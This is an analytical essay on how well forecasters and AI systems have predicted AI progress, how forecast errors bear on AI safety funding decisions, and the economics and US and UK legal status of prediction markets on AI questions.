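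Todd blames two mistakes for the less accurate forecasts. First, Todd's forecasts in early 2025 fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, at a time when it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Second, Todd treated test scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points each year. If a score has doubled in a year from 5% to 10%, adding five points a year gives 25% three years later, while continued doubling gives 80%. Todd says that forecasts made from the end of 2025, after correcting both mistakes, were more accurate.

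The LEAP panel has slightly raised its forecast of AI's impact by 2040, which it rates on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel's date for AGI needs careful reading. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying these medians gives a rough unconditional forecast:

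by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The typical expert gave less than a 50% chance that there would be a recognised AGI by 2050, although the Forecasting Research Institute gives 2050 as the median date. Under the Institute's demanding definition, an AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

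### A group that was about right on test scores

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. They came mainly through its newsletter and social media, and most had a few years' experience in AI at most. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would be extremely bad. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

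| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
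| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were roughly right about the tests, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and predicted more than three times the actual level of public concern. An outdated starting figure explains a little of the revenue error. The companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, so someone who expected revenue to triple should have predicted $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

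The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the accurate test forecasts would "naively" put the world on track for AI to overtake humans by 2030. But the respondents who expected this after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results give little reason to trust one group over the other. As in the tournament, the short-term questions could not settle the long-term argument, because people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean.

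Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 40% chance that it would raise its rating for persuasion, but the question never resolved because OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. If strategists use a company's own ratings as an indicator, the company can remove that indicator.

### Where forecasters expected too much

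Some forecasters overestimated other things besides public concern and software repairs. Three AI Futures Project staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey, but two of them did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. In Todd's comparison, leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

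Forecasters have a poorer record on how much AI helps the people who use it. They expected language models to help novices in the laboratory trial much more than the models did. The AI Digest respondents made the opposite error on almost the same subject. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. A model can reach that rating by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. Whether forecasters underestimated AI's danger in biology therefore depends on whether the measure is a company's assessment of its model or novices' performance in the laboratory.

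Epoch AI discusses a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Companies' spending on AI has grown faster than almost anyone expected, which is evidence against the second half of the remark. Todd notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output, as most forecasters expected, and this is evidence for it.

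Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that political forecasts have done worse than technical ones. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a detailed story of the years to 2026. It correctly described chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changes people's political views, and an internet split into ideological camps. Kokotajlo or later evaluators judged these political predictions mostly wrong. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, Kokotajlo and others predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

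Nardo's evidence is two scenarios involving the same person, so it can't show how good forecasters are at politics in general. The explanation is plausible, though. Forecasters can extrapolate from ten years of test scores, but they have no similar trend for predicting how voters will respond to an AI disaster or whether the United States and China will negotiate. The effect of most AI laws depends on questions like these, so a forecaster who predicts the next model's abilities well may still be a poor judge of what a campaign for a law would achieve.

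### Why forecasters brought their dates forward

Some forecasters have made large revisions within months. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Yet the forecasters also estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, so that scenario had been too fast. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

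The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. All the project's forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

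The revision depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR said that it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up in proportional terms, then

2^0.8 = 1.74

1.3^0.8 = 1.23

A result at the bottom of METR's range would have been much less surprising under the August model. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other trends and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the methods use METR's estimate and another uses workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

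*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Forecasts in large surveys had already moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between one survey and the next, to 2047. The same researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, a 69-year difference caused by the wording of the question.

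The averaging rule for indicator questions implies that a forecaster who expects the next revision to be towards an earlier date should make that revision now. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest bias, but three in a row are only weak evidence of it. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the project's three revisions in 2026 would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

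A revised date shows that events surprised the forecaster, but the forecast remains unresolved, and the new date may prove as wrong as the old one.

### Can AI do the forecasting?

Strategists have reason to want AI systems that can replace human panels, which are slow and expensive. The main comparison between AI and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from regularly updated data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts.

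In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these, from the start-up Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The institute warned that the results might change as more questions resolve.

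Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to the benchmark. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it drew on comments by members of the LEAP panel:

- The superforecasters made their predictions once, in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions. A statistical adjustment for difficulty has to connect the two.
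- Many of the questions reward quick access to data more than judgment.
- New systems take the test every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck.

Good Judgment has a commercial reason to raise these points, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts the first and planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

Another problem is that forecasters on the market questions could see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether they improved on it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Others had singled out both before the analysis, which gives some reason to test them alone. When tested that way, each beats the price (p = 0.004 and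 p = 0.017, respectively). This is at best suggestive evidence that either adds something to a market.

Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
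| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models are much weaker than the best specialised systems, but the comparison should still worry safety funders because no active market exists on whether a research grant will reduce the risk from AI. A system whose score depends heavily on market prices may do far worse on such a question than its rank suggests.

Metaculus reduced this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' predictions from the competing AI systems. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the best bots on 99 questions (Metaculus, 2026). The bots finished 1.25 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. They had been 20 points behind in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger.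 Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Judging interventions requires other kinds of questions, such as conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and its experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters.

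Causal forecasts are harder still because of confounding. AI could in principle forecast every combination of the relevant conditions, which would be too much work for a human panel but only an added expense for a machine. The institute is testing whether such forecasts are right in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. This lets them observe what happens both with and without the change, which is the comparison a causal forecast makes. Success in the game would show that a system understands the question, but not that it knows enough about real governments to answer it.

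AI forecasters, like human ones, also underestimate AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Abaluck's plan to let AI evaluators trigger a pause in AI development would rely on this kind of forecast, and evaluators that underestimated the next model's capabilities would trigger the pause too late.

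Forecasts from AI systems can at least challenge a strategy. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres, and they gave estimates of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's allies had recently put much of their money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, and admitted that he was rejecting them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with a belief he held. His doubt was reasonable given the systems' record on AI, but a strategist who trusts forecasts only when they match existing beliefs gets no feedback from them.

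### When bias leaves the ranking alone

Suppose forecasters understate every risk from AI by the same factor, and call that factor k. Then

stated value = k × risk without − k × risk with = k × true value

In a hypothetical case, Programme A lowers a risk from 10% to 8%, and Programme B lowers it from 10% to 9%. Forecasters who understate every risk by a factor of five will say that A lowers it from 2% to 1.6% and B from 2% to 1.8%. A still looks twice as valuable as B, so a foundation that has already decided to spend the money on AI safety will choose correctly between them, even though its forecasters are badly wrong.

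The error will mislead a foundation that is deciding between AI safety and malaria nets, because it makes all AI safety work look a fifth as valuable as it is. It can also change the ranking of programmes that address different risks. Suppose a third programme lowers the risk of an engineered pandemic from 3% to 2%, and forecasters judge that risk correctly. The programme is worth one percentage point, half as much as A, but it will seem worth two and a half times as much as A. The 2022 tournament suggests that forecasters' errors often differ between fields, since the same people underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green energy.

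Errors in forecasting the speed of AI progress rarely change every risk estimate by the same factor. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if AI advances quickly and 1% if it advances slowly. Forecasters know this, but give quick progress a 5% chance when the true chance is 50%. One safeguard halves the risk only if progress is quick, and another halves it only if progress is slow.

| | Forecasters' estimate | True figure |
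|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 1.45% | 5.5% |
| Value of the safeguard for quick progress | 0.25 points | 2.5 points |
| Value of the safeguard for slow progress | 0.48 points | 0.25 points |

The forecasters would fund the wrong safeguard, even though they correctly judged how well each one works. Participants in the biological risk study could have made the same error, because most of them expected AI to match expert virologists years later than it did.

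### When AI arrives before the remedy

Many remedies take years to prepare. Their value depends on whether they are ready in time:

value = risk × share of the risk removed × chance of being ready in time

In a hypothetical example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% once AI surpasses human experts. Companies could install better monitoring tools by the end of 2027, which would cut the risk by a tenth. An international inspection system would cut it by four-tenths, but negotiators and engineers would need until 2039 to build it.

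The LEAP figures imply about an 80% chance that recognised AGI will not have arrived by 2039. A forecaster with that view would be nearly certain that it won't arrive before 2028. The AI Futures Project's range for the probability of AI that beats top experts before 2028 has a midpoint of 50%, and a forecaster who shared that view might give only a 5% chance that such AI still won't exist in 2039. The two definitions differ, but they are close enough for an illustration.

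| | Slow forecast | Fast forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the monitoring tools are ready in time | 99% | 50% |
| Value of the monitoring tools | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Chance that the inspection system is ready in time | 80% | 5% |
| Value of the inspection system | 6.4 points | 0.4 points |

The inspection system is worth more than three times as much as the monitoring tools under the slow forecast, but less than half as much under the fast one.

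A funder can average the values across the forecasts without deciding which one is right. The inspection system remains the better choice until the funder is about 88% confident in the fast forecast, because it does much more good than the tools if there is time to build it. If the inspection system removed only two-tenths of the risk, the tools would become the better choice at about 60% confidence. A funder can therefore work out how confident in an early date they would need to be to change their plans. If no reasonable forecaster is that confident, a more accurate timeline would not affect the choice.

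Correcting old forecasts for their usual error is riskier. Someone who noticed that LEAP's experts expected slower progress than occurred might shift every AI forecast earlier, but the same shift would have worsened the AI Digest respondents' forecasts of test scores, which were about right. It would also not improve forecasts of public opinion or treaties.

Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of the preparation they recommend may not be finished in time. They treat this as a reason to hurry. Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or slow the development of the most powerful AI, which would change the comparison between the inspection system and the monitoring tools. If a pause raised the chance of completing the inspection system in time from 5% to 30%, the system's value on the fast forecast would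 rise from 0.4 points to 2.4. The monitoring tools would be worth only 2 points even if they were certain to be ready, so the inspection system, though slower to build, would again be the better choice.

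## Whether markets on AI questions can attract money and operate legally

Many AI forecasting systems do much better when they can see a market price, but few markets cover anything an AI safety funder needs to know. Prediction markets as a whole attract plenty of money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the federal agency that regulates US futures exchanges and the prediction markets registered with it. Its proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), reports that people traded more than $25 billion on those markets in 2025. An investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, puts trading at $120.7 billion a month by late 2026, though that figure may cover more exchanges than the CFTC's.

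Very little of this trading concerns AI risk. Asterisk found that the few useful AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket are too poor to guide a decision. They also rarely cover distant events. Two years is a long time on a real-money exchange, whereas Metaculus, where forecasters stake no money, has questions about 2100.

Bets on AI policy are usually about whether something will happen rather than what effect it would have. In 2024, for example, users of the play-money site Manifold bet on whether California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would become law. The governor vetoed it. Campaigners could see from the price how likely the bill was to become law, but they would have needed a pair of conditional markets to learn anything about its effect on risk.

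### Why important questions trade thinly

Traders win only what other traders lose, and the exchange usually takes a fee. A market therefore needs people who are willing to lose on average. Sports fans will do so for fun, and an airline will accept a small expected loss on fuel futures to protect itself against a rise in fuel prices.

Few people bet on AI questions to hedge a risk or for entertainment. A bookkeeper could hedge by betting that bookkeeping jobs will disappear, but would need a large bet to replace a lost salary. Hardly anyone needs insurance against a monitoring tool catching fewer planted attacks than expected, and nobody watches the results for fun. The remaining bettors are people who think they know better than the market. They have to consider why anyone would take the other side of their bet, and the most likely reason is that the other person knows something too.

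Long-range questions also lock up traders' money. Suppose a trader is sure that an event has a 1% chance of happening within ten years, and the market prices it at 10%. The trader can pay 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The expected payout is 99 cents, so the annual return is

(0.99 / 0.90)^(1/10) − 1 = 0.96%

A deposit at 4% would turn the same 90 cents into $1.33, so the trader does better by not trading, despite being right about the event. Betting against the event beats the deposit only if the event's price is above 33 cents, and betting on it does so only if the price is below 0.7 cents. At any price in between, someone who holds this belief and plans to wait for the result has no reason to trade. A price of 30% could therefore persist because the best-informed people had put their money elsewhere, and a strategist might misread it as a sign that traders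 were alarmed.

The trader could sell early. If the price fell to 1% within a year, they would make 9 cents on 90, a return of 10%. But other traders would have to correct the price soon afterwards, and the same calculation applies to them.

Locked-up money also pushes long-range prices towards 50%. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%. If the price is 18 cents, a buyer expects to gain 2 cents on 18, or 11%. If the price is 22 cents, someone betting against the event expects to gain 2 cents on 78, or 2.6%. A price that is slightly too low therefore attracts money much faster than one that is slightly too high, and the reverse is true of likely events. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are well below 50%, so this bias would make catastrophe look more likely than traders believe.

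### Paying interest on bets

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. By February 2026, Kalshi was offering 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. With 4% interest, the trader in the ten-year example would earn about 5% a year instead of 1%, slightly more than the deposit would pay.

Too few long-range markets have resolved since then to show whether interest makes prices more accurate. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the idea on AI agents instead. Each of 400 simulated markets had ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2 and each starting with $10,000. The true chance of the event was either 5% or 95%. The agents didn't know this, but each saw the results of 200 random draws with the same chance of success. They traded for ten rounds and then divided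 their remaining cash between a safe investment earning 4% a year and a risky one expected to earn 10%. The event resolved after either four days or two years.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
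| Gap between the best offers to buy and sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

Without interest, the agents put far less money into the two-year markets, but the prices were only 0.72 percentage points less accurate. A standard economic model, adapted to the experiment, had predicted a bias of about six points. An earlier analysis of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. It did less to narrow the gap between offers to buy and sell, so trading in the two-year markets remained more expensive.

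Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the long-horizon problem. Distant events are often harder to predict, so some of the apparent bias in real markets may have been ordinary uncertainty. That is plausible, but the experiment was an easy test. Every agent received good information for free, so prices began close to the truth. In a real market on AI, someone has to do the research, then earn enough from trading to pay for it. Maresca also left out agents with a low tolerance for risk because they had rarely traded in trial runs.

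Two years is also short for a question about AI safety. A deposit at 4% grows by 8% in two years and by 48% in ten. Even when the exchanges pay interest, many people would expect to earn more from shares. The exchanges also pay that interest on a position's current value rather than its purchase price. If someone spends $500 on contracts and the price halves, they earn interest on $250, even if their original judgment was sound.

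### What a subsidy buys

A sponsor can supply the money that hedgers and sports fans supply elsewhere. One way is to pay for an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. Hanson's design, in which each forecaster earns their own log score minus the previous forecaster's, works in this way. The sponsor chooses an amount, b, that sets the stakes. A trader who moves the price from p to q receives

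b × ln(q / p) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it does not

A negative result is a loss. If q is the true probability, the trader's expected gain is b × KL(q‖p), where KL is the same measure of divergence that FRI uses for the value of information. The sponsor therefore pays more for news that moves the price further.

Suppose b is $10,000 and a trader correctly moves the price from 10% to 1%. The trader gains $953 if the event doesn't happen and loses $23,026 if it does, for an expected gain of $713. When several people trade in turn, the intermediate prices cancel out, so the amount the sponsor pays depends only on the first and last prices. If the market opened at 50%, the sponsor could lose at most $10,000 × ln 2, or $6,931.

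An expected $713 might pay a skilled researcher for a day's work, and only the first person to correct the price would earn it. To offer about $14,000, enough for a few weeks of research, the sponsor would have to raise b to $200,000 and accept a possible loss of $139,000. A funder could instead hire the researcher directly, but would then have to know in advance who has the answer.

A larger subsidy doesn't raise a trader's return on locked-up money. The trader must set aside $23,026 to earn an expected $713, a return of 3.1%. That is about 13% a year if the question resolves in three months, but 0.3% a year if it resolves in ten years. Raising b increases the deposit and the gain by the same factor, so the return stays the same. To compensate for the ten-year wait, the sponsor would also have to pay interest on the deposit, which at 4% a year would come to about $11,000. Subsidies of this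 kind are therefore much more effective for short-term indicator questions than for distant ones.

They also make prices harder to manipulate. Suppose a campaign group wants the public to see a 30% chance of disaster when the true chance is 10%. Moving the price there would cost the group an expected $116 if b is $1,000, and $1,163 if b is $10,000. Other traders could profit by moving it back, but only if they notice and have money to spare. According to Maresca, recent research found that manipulation can affect prices for a long time, and that thin markets are easier to manipulate.

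Polymarket uses a simpler subsidy. It pays people who keep competitive buy and sell offers open, so that others can trade without moving the price far. It concentrates these rewards on popular markets. At one point it was spending an average of $17,000 a day across the site, but only $5 a day on whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. It had about 25 AI markets at the time, many on questions such as which chatbot would lead a public ranking. Paying $30 a day on each of ten better questions for six months would cost about $55,000, which is a small sum for a large foundation and much less than Fradkin and colleagues' proposal for well-funded markets would require.

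Rewards like these will produce more trading but not necessarily better forecasts, because people earn them by posting offers, whether or not they have studied AI.

### Does real money make forecasts better?

Sponsors could avoid much of this expense if play money worked just as well. In the best-known comparison, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues followed the same games from the 2003 American football season on TradeSports, where people bet real money, and on NewsFutures, where they bet play money. The two were about equally accurate. They suggested that real money gives people more reason to look for information, while play money gives more weight to people with good records. People can only build up a lot of play money by forecasting well, whereas a bad forecaster with a large salary can keep betting real money.

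Football may be a special case because fans study it without being paid. Rosenbloom and Notz repeated the comparison in 2006 and found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on subjects other than sport. That result is more relevant to AI questions, where the useful research is often dull. The inflated play-money forecasts in Optimism's trial are another reason for caution about play money, although the trial had no matching real-money market.

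Reputation can motivate forecasters without a market. On a few dozen questions that Metaculus and Manifold had both asked, Metaculus's combined forecasts were somewhat more accurate than Manifold's play-money prices. This doesn't show that reputation motivates people better than play money, because Metaculus also weights its forecasters by their records. None of these comparisons include ten-year questions, where reputation has a practical advantage because someone who gives a forecast for 2040 on Metaculus doesn't lock up anything they could have used on another question.

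A funder has some reason to pay real money for forecasts on short-term questions that need hard research, through a market or tournament prizes. The case for real money is weak on distant questions unless someone also pays interest on traders' stakes. Sites where users don't stake real money also avoid most of the legal trouble that exchanges face.

### Which AI contracts US law allows

The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures and swaps traded on registered exchanges. Swaps can include contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". An exchange that offers such contracts to the public must register with the CFTC and follow its rules.

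Contracts on wages, chip sales or a law that would cost AI companies money seem to fit this definition easily. A contract on whether an AI system will solve a famous puzzle is more debatable, although the answer could affect the developer's share price. The act's definition of a commodity is even broader and excludes little except onions and cinema box-office receipts.

The CFTC can stop an exchange from listing a contract that the agency finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or similar activity that the agency identifies by rule. In 2023 it used this power to block Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, but a federal court overturned the decision the next year. In 2024 the CFTC proposed treating bets on elections as gaming, but it formally withdrew the proposal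 in February 2026 (CFTC, 2026).

The agency proposed a replacement in June 2026. Under that proposal, it would consider whether a contract's price provides useful information, whether someone could manipulate the market, and whether the exchange could supervise it. Mayer Brown's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists subjects that would generally escape this review altogether, including economic indicators, election results and political activities. These invented contracts show how the proposal might apply to AI:

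| Contract | Probable treatment under the June proposal |
|---|---|
| Will the number of US bookkeepers fall by 20% by 2030? | No review, because it concerns an economic indicator |
| Will Congress require outside audits of AI models by 2028? | No review, because it concerns political activity |
| Will terrorists use AI to start an epidemic by 2028? | The CFTC could review and ban it |
| Will criminals use AI to steal $100 million from a bank by 2028? | The CFTC could review and ban it |

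The last two bear most directly on the harm that safety work is meant to prevent, and they are also the most likely to be banned. An exchange could argue that their prices would help governments prepare, but the CFTC would also have to consider whether the contracts gave anyone a reason to commit the crime. A contract on how AI systems score in a test of dangerous biological knowledge would avoid this problem, but the link between those scores and an actual attack would again be a matter of opinion.

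On 4 December 2026 the agency approved a final rule under the same title. According to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026), the final rule amends Regulation 40.11, the existing rule on these subjects, and adds a new appendix.

Some lawyers think the CFTC has become too friendly to the industry. In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, Shaw (2026) accuses it of misapplying the act and burdening itself with red tape. If Shaw's view prevails under a later administration, contracts that are legal now could lose their protection before they resolve.

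### The dispute with the states

State governments regulate gambling, and many regard Kalshi's sports contracts as unlicensed betting. Kalshi replies that the contracts are swaps, which only the CFTC may regulate. Three federal appeals courts have split on the question, according to *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026). In late October 2026, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, one day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

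New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, and Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia have urged the court to take the case (Tupikova (2026), *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). The CFTC is trying to strengthen its position through rulemaking. In October it excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed adding event contracts to that definition (Tupikova (2026), *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes this as a claim to authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture.

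AI contracts are easier to defend as swaps than football contracts are, because employers, investors and insurers all have money at stake in how quickly AI improves. A ruling that only sports contracts fall under state law might leave AI markets untouched. But the exchanges have built much of their business on sport, and losing it would leave them less money to spend on unpopular questions. A broader ruling could require the exchanges to meet each state's rules separately.

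This uncertainty matters most for long-range contracts. A sponsor who pays for a five-year market on AI and employment needs the exchange to remain legal and solvent for five years. Traders who doubt it will remain so have another reason to stay away, even if it pays interest on their positions.

### Employees who already know the answer

AI company staff often know a model's release date, test scores and safety problems before anyone else. If they could bet freely, their trades would make prices more accurate but would also drive other traders away.

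Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the event has a 50% chance. A tenth of traders already know the outcome, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. Then 55% of orders will be to buy if the event is going to happen, and 45% if it isn't. A market maker should therefore raise their estimate to 55% after an order to buy and lower it to 45% after an order to sell. To avoid losing money, they must charge 55 cents for a contract and pay only 45. Ordinary traders lose 5 cents per contract on average, which covers the market maker's losses to insiders. On a question about one company's next model, the share of insiders could be much higher.

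In the US, the CFTC's anti-fraud rule forbids trading on important non-public information that the trader obtained by deception or is using in breach of a duty. An engineer who bets on a release date after promising to keep it secret would probably break this rule, but an outsider who worked out the date from public job advertisements would not. It is less clear whether the rule stops a company from betting on its own plans, because commodity law has long allowed businesses to hedge using what they know about themselves.

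Prosecutors have begun to bring such cases. In September 2026, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audited (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). An outside auditor of AI models would be in a similar position, with access to confidential test results from several companies.

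Anonymous betting on regulated exchanges will also become harder. A CFTC rule announced in November will require them to collect data on traders' identities starting on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova (2026), *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Kalshi has been trying to show that it polices insider trading itself (Hong (2026), *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill in January 2026 to stop federal officials from betting on government decisions when they have inside information. The bill would cover an official who had seen a draft AI regulation, but not the staff of companies the regulation would apply to.

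Employees who can influence the result are another problem. In September the CFTC warned exchanges about contracts on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event, because they are especially easy to manipulate (Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). A contract on whether an AI company will announce that it has built AGI has the same weakness, since the chief executive could make the announcement whatever the company's systems can do. Contracts on official employment figures or independent tests are safer, although the people who run the tests would also have to stay out of the market.

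These rules keep useful information from safety strategists. An employee who knows about an unreported incident can't lawfully profit by betting that the year's count will be high, so the price will mostly reflect what outsiders suspect. A company could instead run an internal market with play money or small prizes, open only to staff who are allowed to know about incidents. Ford and Hewlett-Packard ran internal markets. The company would learn what its employees expect, but outsiders would see only the results it chose to publish.

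Britain treats these bets mainly as gambling. The Gambling Act 2005 covers bets on whether something will happen or is true, which would include almost any question about AI. A company that lets customers bet against one another needs a licence from the Gambling Commission. It can't easily sell the same bets to the public as financial products, because in 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority banned firms from selling binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, to ordinary investors.

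Britain can also prosecute insiders for cheating at gambling. In 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, including some who had worked in politics. An employee in an AI company's London office who bet on a secret release date might face the same charge.
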